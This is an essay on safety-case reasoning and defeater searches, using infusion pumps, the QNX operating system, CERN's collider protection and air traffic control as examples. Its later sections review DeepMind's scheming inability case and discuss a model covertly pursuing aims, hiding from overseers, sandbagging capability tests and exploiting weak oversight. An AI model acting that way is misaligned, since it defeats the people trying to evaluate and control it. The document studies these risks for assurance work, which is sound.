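Suppose a patient receives 130 millilitres in an hour instead of 100. G is false, so at least one of three things went wrong: a subgoal was false, the strategy was incorrect, or the hospital was using the pump outside the stated context. We cannot tell from the overdose alone which of these happened or, if a subgoal was false, which one it was. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them.

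The earlier doubts give a rough idea of where to look. If they do not overlap, the context held, and each fault was equally likely to lead to this overdose, the probabilities after the accident are in proportion to the doubts before it:

| What was wrong | Doubt before the accident | Probability after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 0.02 | 11% |
| P2 | 0.03 | 17% |
| P3 | 0.05 | 28% |
| The strategy | 0.08 | 44% |

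The reviewers were 92% sure of the strategy, but it is now more likely to be at fault than any single subgoal. The fault is still more likely than not to be in one of the subgoals.

Investigators narrow this down with further evidence. If the pump's log shows that the controller commanded 100, and a counter on the motor shows that it pushed 100, suspicion moves from P1 and P2 to P3. This only works if the log and the counter are accurate, so the investigators now have to trust more claims than before. If the counter sticks, for example, they would wrongly clear a motor that had run too fast.

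The safety case the manufacturer wrote also affects what an accident refutes. In the Wisconsin hospital, a misplaced fitting let the drug run in while the pump was paused. If the pump's case had rested on P1 and P2 alone, both could have been true despite the accident, which would have shown that the strategy was inadequate and that the developers had to repair the argument. If the case had included P3, the accident would have shown that P3 was false and left the strategy intact. The developers would then have to find out why their evidence for P3 was misleading.

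People can always find a way to protect a favourite part of the argument. For example, a manufacturer could say that loading the tubing wrongly is not "routine hospital use", so the accident lies outside the context and refutes nothing. Whether this is fair depends on the context stated in the case beforehand. If it was "nurses start, pause and stop infusions, change bags and open the pump door", a reader would expect it to include slightly misplaced tubing.

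Bloomfield and Rushby face a similar choice on a larger scale. They argue that the kind of assurance used for airliners can justify confidence in safety, and they acknowledge that the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, caused by design faults in its flight-control software, seem to contradict this. They reply that Boeing was not following the established safety requirements and that the regulator's oversight was weak, so the crashes show only that the methods need a genuine safety culture to work. They may well be right, but a defender could say the same after any crash, so the reply is convincing only where there is separate evidence of bad practice. In replying this way, they also concede that every safety case depends on the developer following the method honestly, although few cases list this as a subgoal.

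### Arguing confidence separately

After an accident, investigators need to know why people trusted each part of the argument. This is hard to tell from many safety cases because they mix claims about the system with claims about how carefully people worked. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it prevents harm. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument.

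A small black rectangle on a line in the diagram marks each place where the safety argument relies on something that needs defending. There are three kinds of place: the step from subgoals to a goal, the use of a piece of context such as a hazard list, and the use of a piece of evidence. For each step, the confidence argument has to establish that:

- there are good reasons to believe the step;
- the authors have identified the gaps in their knowledge about it, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits;
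- the remaining gaps are acceptable.

A gap can be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because such evidence would barely weaken the rest of the argument. For example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. Hawkins and colleagues answer that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests on the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document anyway.

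The rectangle on the infusion pump's strategy would be a natural place for the work described so far, including the proof from the inequalities, the record of the search and the 0.08 of remaining doubt. The valve tests belong at a different rectangle, under P3. Readers can then see at once that the material on the strategy, however extensive, contains nothing about the valve.

Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument makes both clearer and the safety argument smaller. The separation also removes an excuse for adding material "just in case", because every item in the confidence argument has to support a particular point in the safety argument. It also shows where to search for contrary evidence, since each gap is a place where nobody has looked.

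A complete confidence argument would take a great deal of extra writing, because it would cover every step, every piece of context and every piece of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for a large case. Writers would then have to choose the most important points, and may leave out the one that later fails. Somebody also has to judge the confidence argument as a whole, because several lines of argument may share the same weakness. The confidence argument also has steps and evidence of its own, which a sceptic can question. Hawkins and colleagues stop when no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence is relevant, which is practical but still relies on judgement.

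McGeorge and Glomsrud think a separate argument is unnecessary. They attach a written justification to each strategy, and reason that justified confidence in every justification and premise automatically gives people justified confidence in the conclusion. A written justification is clearly enough for the pump's strategy, whose proof takes four lines. But a claim that the list of hazards is complete may need pages of argument about who made the list and how, and putting those pages in a separate argument then seems worthwhile.

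### Chains of strategies

Most subgoals are goals of strategies further down. P1 might rest on claims about the software's arithmetic, its handling of typing errors and its memory. If reviewers confirm every strategy and the evidence at the bottom is good, the top goal should follow. For this to work, Bloomfield and colleagues say, each subclaim must match the claim that the step below it supports. Their software enforces the match by using a single box in the diagram for both.

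People who share a box see the same words but may interpret them differently. In Hawkins and colleagues' insulin pump, one strategy divides infusions into those the patient commanded and those nobody commanded. Every infusion is either commanded or not, so the division covers them all. But some insulin pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and an attacker might send one. The people responsible for commanded infusions may leave the attack out because the patient did not request it, and those responsible for uncommanded infusions may leave it out because the pump did receive a command. Both groups could then confirm their own strategies without either having dealt with the attack.

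The same thing can happen with P1. Suppose the team that proves it takes "the controller commands" to mean C′, the rate the software calculates, while the proof of G uses C, the rate in the signal that reaches the motor. If an attacker or an electrical fault changes the signal on the way, the software may calculate 100 while the motor receives 300. The patient then receives three times the prescribed rate, even though the motor obeys its signal, no extra fluid enters, and the lower team has correctly shown that C′ ≤ 1.1R. The proof also needs C ≤ C′, which neither strategy states.

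McGeorge and Glomsrud make such links explicit with contracts, an idea from computer science. A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Wherever one component's assumption relies on another's guarantee, somebody must show that the guarantee implies the assumption. The guarantee may be stronger than the assumption, but not weaker or about something else. For example, software that never calculates more than 105% of the prescribed rate would satisfy an assumption of at most 110%. A guarantee about C′ does not imply an assumption about C, so the gap becomes visible when someone tries to connect the two. Each link has its own small argument, so if the manufacturer replaces the controller, reviewers can re-examine that link without reviewing the argument about the motor again.

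Claims have to match in their conditions as well as their wording. Murugesan and colleagues have authors record the object each claim is about, the property it asserts and the environment in which it applies. If engineers tested the motor at room temperature but the goal covers use in a cold ambulance, the recorded environments differ, even though both boxes state that the motor never pushes fluid faster than commanded.

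Two branches can also each be sound but rest on assumptions that no single pump can satisfy. The evidence for P1 might assume that the pump's wireless link is always on, so that the software has the latest drug limits, while the evidence for P2 assumes that the link is off, so that radio signals cannot disturb the motor. Murugesan and colleagues check for such conflicts between reusable pieces of argument, again with rules that people write in advance. Reviewers who look for an ordinary infusion that satisfies all the subgoals should therefore check that it also satisfies the assumptions at the bottom of the case, where this conflict lies.

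Doubts accumulate along a chain even when all the meanings match. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument in which every step rests on four claims and each item at the bottom has 99% confidence. Under the product rule, confidence is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and 0.07 after four, when the argument rests on 256 items. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the guaranteed confidence after four levels is zero.

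If the steps themselves are beyond doubt, both rules depend only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom, however many levels lie between, so a shorter argument is not necessarily safer. An extra level can even help if it replaces one doubtful step with two that people can check. For example, under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers may argue directly from the program to its high-level requirements for the less critical of the software levels that Bloomfield and Rushby compare, but for more critical software they must go through detailed low-level requirements first. This takes more evidence, but each smaller step can be so much more reliable that overall confidence rises.

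Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when such calculations give so little confidence. Part of their answer is that the rules include no information about the machine. A control system reads its sensors many times a second, so it often corrects a small error within a few cycles, and duplicated parts can outvote a faulty one. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare the parts of an argument and find the weak ones, and leave the final decision to human judgement.

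## What happened when the method was used on real safety cases

Engineers and researchers have searched for defeaters in the safety cases of an operating system, a particle collider, an air traffic control system and an AI model. At one company they found problems that six earlier safety cases had missed. Most of the problems and doubts they reported concern false subgoals or weak evidence, and only a few concern gaps in a strategy, partly because the teams looked for every kind of doubt, not only for circumstances in which the subgoals hold and the goal fails. Their results therefore support the general practice of arguing against a safety case more than this form of it.

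### BlackBerry QNX's operating system

BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all six satisfied the auditors. Each time, it wrote the argument in GSN for the auditors and again as a Bayesian belief network (a diagram of linked probabilities) for its own safety engineers. For the product's 2018 certification, the company dropped the Bayesian version. Its engineers instead added their doubts to the GSN argument and tried to eliminate them, as in eliminative argumentation.

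Hobbs reports that they eliminated most of the doubts but also found more than twenty problems in the company's procedures and software that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed the trivial ones at once. Others needed slower changes to the company's processes, so QNX sent thirteen "concession requests" to TÜV Rheinland, the body that certified the product. A concession request admits that a company does not yet meet part of a safety standard and sets out a plan to correct this.

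Hobbs gives three examples:

- QNX required programmers to run an automated check on each code change and publish the results for the reviewer. They did so for the first version of a change, but not always for the corrected versions that followed.
- QNX sends customers a regular document about bugs that could affect safety. It did not always go out on time, so managers now track its timing in their quarterly quality review.
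- Engineers test the core of the operating system by deliberately introducing errors. These errors did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use, so the engineers made the tests more realistic.

In the first two examples, a subgoal was false because people were not doing what the safety case claimed. Only the third example concerns whether one claim is enough to establish another, since the software could survive every error the engineers introduced and still fail when a real one occurred. A reviewer who assumed the subgoals were true and tested only the strategies would have missed the first two problems.

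Hobbs concedes that an ordinary audit could have found all three, although none had. The report doesn't include the number of doubts the engineers raised or the time they spent on them. The engineers had six earlier cases to learn from, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. But they had also had six chances to find the problems, and a seventh case of the same kind seems unlikely to have suddenly exposed more than twenty. The change in method probably explains some of the improvement, though nobody can say how much.

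### The Large Hadron Collider's protection system

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots and can damage the machine if it strays. A protection system monitors the machine for problems and, when necessary, diverts the beams into a large graphite block. It has to finish within 400 microseconds (millionths of a second).

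The system's published time limits provide a simple example of a sound strategy. Monitors detect a stray beam and report it within 80 microseconds, a second subsystem passes on the signal within 120, and removing the beams takes at most 178, for a total of at most 378 microseconds. If the beams were still in the ring after 400 microseconds, at least one of the three stages must have overrun, provided that nothing else causes a delay.

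*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a full case for this system. A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, wrote it from public documents years after CERN had built the machine. The argument has 506 boxes, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. The case took 91.9 working days, including the time the team spent learning how the system works. The protection system cost roughly $200 million.

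Most of the defeaters describe how a component might fail. For example, one claim is that the signal to remove the beams arrives in under 100 microseconds, and a defeater is that damage to the transmission line might block it. The team answered that a damaged line carries no signal, and that the system treats the absence of a signal as an instruction to remove the beams.

One defeater closely resembles the gap in the infusion pump's strategy. The claim was that the equipment for removing the beams would safely absorb any stray particles. The natural evidence is that its absorbers can withstand the heat of a beam of normal density. But an abnormally dense beam could make the claim false even if the absorbers met their specification. The engineer who wrote this part of the argument couldn't rule out such a beam, because another subsystem monitors the beam. The team closed the gap by linking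 to the argument about that subsystem, much as P3 closes the gap between the motor and the patient.

The team made six such links between parts of the argument. Four directly answered a defeater, and the other two supported a claim just below one. The argument had one branch for each of four subsystems, so an engineer working on one branch could easily overlook how it depended on another.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. After their review, the 105 defeaters fell into these groups:

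| What the public documents contain | Defeaters |
| --- | --- |
| A detailed account of the risk and how CERN deals with it | 80 |
| Measures that address the risk, without a detailed account of it | 14 |
| No account of how CERN reduces the risk, which stays in the argument as a remaining risk | 7 |
| No discussion of the scenario | 3 |
| The doubt turned out to be irrelevant | 1 |

The main finding is the ten relevant doubts in the third and fourth rows. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the same case by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, calls ten of the defeaters "unmitigated risks" that CERN's experts agreed were valid. Viger and colleagues claim only that the public documents did not detail them. Their claim is safer to rely on, because the machine may have protections that the public documents don't describe.

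Viger and colleagues also calculated how accurately the team had identified doubts. CERN's experts agreed that all 102 doubts the team considered relevant were relevant, which gives a precision of 1. The experts also pointed out six relevant doubts that the team had missed. Two were doubts the team had dismissed as irrelevant, three were claims that the experts turned into doubts, and one was new. The team had therefore found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, which gives a recall of 0.94.

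The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes only doubts that the team or the experts reading its argument thought of, so any doubt they all missed could not lower it. Most of the doubts were also easier to find because the public documents already dealt with them. Viger and colleagues expect both figures to be lower for a less mature system.

CERN's experts made 20 comments, and the team corrected claims and added evidence, context and a new defeater. The team also used the argument to propose measures of the system's performance, but CERN was already tracking them. Neither report describes a change to the collider. The clearest practical benefit is a public example of realistic size, which Gohar and Lutz later used to test language models.

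### Adding evidence as it arrives

The CERN team could search documents about a finished machine, but developers often have to write a safety case before all the evidence exists. Diemert and colleagues propose an incremental method for this situation. For each doubt, developers state in advance how confident they will be once particular evidence arrives. They use four levels: unknown, low, moderate and high. For a sorting program, for instance, code inspection and testing might give moderate confidence that there is no defect, and a formal proof would raise it to high.

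The researchers illustrate the method with a fragment of a safety case for an air traffic control system, which draws on their experience with a system for Canada's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to tell aircraft apart. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that no two aircraft share a code for longer than a tolerable number of seconds, X.

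One doubt is that an aircraft arriving from elsewhere may have a code that is already in use. The authors respond that the duplicate will be detected and resolved in time. Software tests, simulations and past field data support the claim about detection, but the simulations may have covered too few operating conditions. The simulation scripts come from real operations, which gives the authors only low confidence that the simulations covered enough conditions. An analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise that confidence to high, but it is not yet available, so they conclude that they cannot yet resolve the original doubt with high confidence.

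The result is a plan for getting better evidence, and the fragment shows which analysis to do next. But the fragment is only an illustration. Diemert and colleagues list just two doubts about the top claim, for brevity, and do not report whether the missing analysis later exposed a fault.

More evidence also cannot fix an inadequate strategy. Suppose X is 60 seconds, and the subgoals are that the system detects every duplicate within 50 seconds and that controllers resolve it within 50 seconds of detection. Both could be true while two aircraft share a code for 100 seconds. Before anyone collects evidence for the subgoals, a reviewer should therefore check that together they keep the total time within X.

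### Is there a controlled comparison?

Researchers could test whether searching for defeaters works better than writing an ordinary safety case by giving the same system to several similar teams. Every team would have the same amount of time to write a safety case, and half would also use that time to search for defeaters. If the researchers planted some flaws beforehand, they could count how many of them each team missed.

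Neither QNX nor the CERN team ran a controlled comparison of this kind. QNX compared its 2018 case only with its own earlier ones. Viger and colleagues left comparison with other methods outside the scope of their study, and none of the earlier evaluations they review is such a comparison. Rees, in *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, discusses the method in relation to other leading hazard and risk assessment methods for the same CERN system. The industrial reports therefore give good reason to think that searching for defeaters finds real problems, but they don't provide a basis for estimating how many more it finds than a careful ordinary review.

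### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

The safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 argues that the model lacks two abilities it would need to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing unintended aims. One is stealth, the ability to act without the people overseeing it noticing. The other is situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its circumstances and being able to use them. In simplified form, the argument is:

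- **Goal:** the model cannot cause severe harm, even if its aims are wrong.
- **Q1:** to cause severe harm, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness.
- **Q2:** the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The strategy is deductively valid. Suppose that Q1 and Q2 are true and the model can cause severe harm. Then it has both abilities by Q1 but lacks at least one by Q2, which is a contradiction. A critic who accepts both subgoals as written must therefore accept the goal.

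The proof works only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, whereas a company would use it with other software, such as tools and a memory. If Q1 is about this larger system and Q2 is about the model alone, both subgoals could be true and the goal false, because the larger system could have both abilities even though the model lacks one. The pump example had the same problem with the phrase "the controller commands".

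Another problem is that the goal covers every kind of severe harm, but DeepMind's reasoning is about harm through scheming. Q1 is probably false if it also covers every kind of harm, since an unreliable model might cause severe harm by mistake. Limiting Q1 to scheming makes it easier to defend, but then the strategy no longer supports such a broad goal. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the goal or adding arguments about the other kinds of harm.

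Two members of the team went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. One defeater is about the wording of the goal, 11 are about Q1 and the claims below it, and 8 are about Q2 and its evidence.

Some of the defeaters concern the "at least one" in Q2. The reviewers argue that a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm, for instance if people gave it the information it lacked. They recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both. Their argument is really an objection to Q1, because if severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent it.

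The recommendation would still help. If DeepMind could show that the model lacks both abilities, Q1 could be weakened to "severe harm requires at least one of them", which is easier to defend. Some doubt would remain, because DeepMind had noted that another superhuman ability, such as coding that people cannot follow, might be enough to cause severe harm.

### What the three counter-cases attack

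The reviewers also built three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, without trying to prove that the model is dangerous.

| Counter-case | What it mainly attacks | What could be true if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests do not justify the claim | The evidence for Q2 | The model did badly on the tests but has the abilities |
| DeepMind relies too much on human oversight | A subgoal, Q1 | The model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth |
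| DeepMind assures only the product | The strategy of basing a deployment decision on tests of the model | The test results are correct, but deployment is still unsafe |

**The tests.** This counter-case contains six arguments, which concern different parts of the evidence:

| Argument | Evidence it weakens |
| --- | --- |
| The model may have performed below its real ability | Both abilities |
| The awareness tests cover too little | Awareness |
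| The stealth tests provide less support than their number suggests | Stealth |
| Tests of outward behaviour cannot give enough assurance when the possible harm is severe | Both abilities |
| The awareness tests show what the model did, not what it understood | Awareness |
| DeepMind did not argue that tests of behaviour are enough by themselves | Both abilities |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests measure essentially the same ability, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They consider only two of the five stealth tests meaningful support for DeepMind's claim, and two others weak evidence against it.

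The reviewers say that any one of the six arguments would be enough if it were strong. That is correct for the claim they attack, that the tests show the model lacks *both* abilities, but Q2 requires the model to lack only one. If the awareness tests were worthless and the stealth tests excellent, Q2 would still have good support. To undermine Q2, a critic therefore needs either an argument that weakens both sets of tests or a separate argument against each.

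This does not save DeepMind's case, because the reviewers found both sets of tests inadequate. Using the comparison behind Good's measure, they judged that the results give moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in real use. They did not publish numerical scores, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

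**Human oversight.** DeepMind supports Q1 partly by comparing the model with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. One objection in the counter-case is that DeepMind does not say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. Another is that ordinary oversight often fails, and commercial pressure may make oversight of AI even weaker.

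The reviewers looked for real events that contradict the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two such events involved no skill at hiding. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code.

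The CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample to the claim as written. The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so it does not count unless they lower the threshold. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could exclude them by restricting the claim to deliberate harm. It would then have to explain why controls that missed a mistake would catch the same change made deliberately.

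The same counter-case contains an objection to a strategy lower in the argument. Even if ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm, and a company oversees its AI models just as closely, a model might still cause severe harm because it can produce more work than people can realistically review. The conclusion could therefore be false even though both premises are true. To rule this out, DeepMind would need to add a subgoal stating that models resemble people closely enough for the same oversight to work on them.

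**Product assurance.** The last counter-case concerns what tests of a model leave out. It has four parts:

- The company may update the model after testing it.
- The testing system may itself be faulty or compromised.
- The company may weaken its oversight later.
- The staff may lack the skills or the safety culture to use the results well.

The second part is an objection to the evidence, while the others are mainly objections to the step from "this model passed" to "it is safe to deploy". For example, every test result could be correct, but the company could then deploy a different version from the one tested.

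The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used its safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, DeepMind may never have relied on the step they attack. The objection still matters for any company that does rely on it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because test aircraft do not crash.

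### DeepMind's part in the review and a later use of the case

DeepMind took only a small part in the review. It clarified what it meant by the goal before the project began, and it could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the whole case depends heavily on the oversight challenged in the second counter-case.

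The published review contains no point-by-point reply from DeepMind. The closest thing to a reply is in the original case, where DeepMind listed some of the doubts itself but said it expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so under Assurance 2.0 the goal remains unsupported.

The review made recommendations but did not repair the argument. It drew only on what DeepMind had published, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. The safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for only four months, and the review appeared about a year after the case. The review is therefore more useful as a test of the argument than as a guide to any current model.

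It is also hard to tell how much the structured method contributed. Before the detailed work began, each member of the team read the case alone and wrote down initial doubts. Together, these doubts included many of the points that the team later developed. The members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the exercise doesn't show what untrained readers would have found. Still, a few people reading a case independently may expose its main weaknesses within days, and a developer could then concentrate the slower work on those.

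In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the review, reused DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They withdrew the inherited claim about oversight, changed the related defeaters, and considered a new claim about taking the system down if something goes wrong.

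They raised three challenges to the new claim, all about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the AI's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code already in products the company has shipped. The last is a good test of a strategy because people could get hurt even if both subgoals were true. The company could detect a problem and switch off the coding agent promptly, but the agent's code would still be running in robots that customers had bought.

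The authors report that this kind of analysis changed the imagined system and the decision about it, as well as the argument. This is encouraging because a search for defeaters is most useful when it leads to a safer design. But the company is fictional, and the authors have not yet tried their proposed tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A team that finds 20 defeaters has to start somewhere. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues proposed ordering defeaters by four factors:

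- how much the doubt could reduce the probability that the top claim is true;
- how much it could damage the logic of the argument;
- how likely the doubt is to be sustained;
- how much work it would take to resolve.

The team must eventually resolve every defeater, whatever the order, because a single unresolved one leaves the top claim unsupported. But a good order can save a lot of work. Suppose the pump's developers worry that gravity might move the fluid and that a rare rounding error might affect the controller. The first worry is likely to be sustained, and they can check it in an afternoon with a bag and some tubing. The rounding error is unlikely and would take weeks of code analysis to check. They should check gravity first, partly because the fix, a new valve, might force them to repeat other tests.

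Barrett and colleagues tried their ideas on the safety case about cyberattacks discussed earlier, a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of *new kinds* of attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to this claim, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

Part of the support for the claim of "no risk" is the seven-day deadline for taking the system offline. The missing argument matters because an attack could do its damage on the first day, so the claim could be false even if the developer met the deadline. The developer would need either a weaker claim or a further subgoal about how much harm an attack could do in a week.

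Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be sustained. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of all the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. For seven of the defeaters, the average estimates were between 62% and 73%. The average for the eighth, that a model might scheme and so defeat an attempt to measure its abilities, was 19%.

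These estimates don't help much in choosing an order, because the averages for the seven likely defeaters differ by at most 11 percentage points, and each estimate typically varied by 4 to 7 points between runs. The agreement among the copies is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model probably share the same blind spots. Barrett and colleagues found that the method was better calibrated than a public forecasting site on a selected set of questions, but those questions had clear answers that anyone could check later, unlike a doubt such as "developers have an incentive not to shut the system down".

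They also calculated that, for one small part of the cyber argument with seven components, 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Seven defeaters that each have a 60% to 75% chance of being sustained are very far from that standard, so the team will have to deal with all of them. When the probabilities are this similar, it makes sense to start with the doubts that are easy to check and could force a change in the design.
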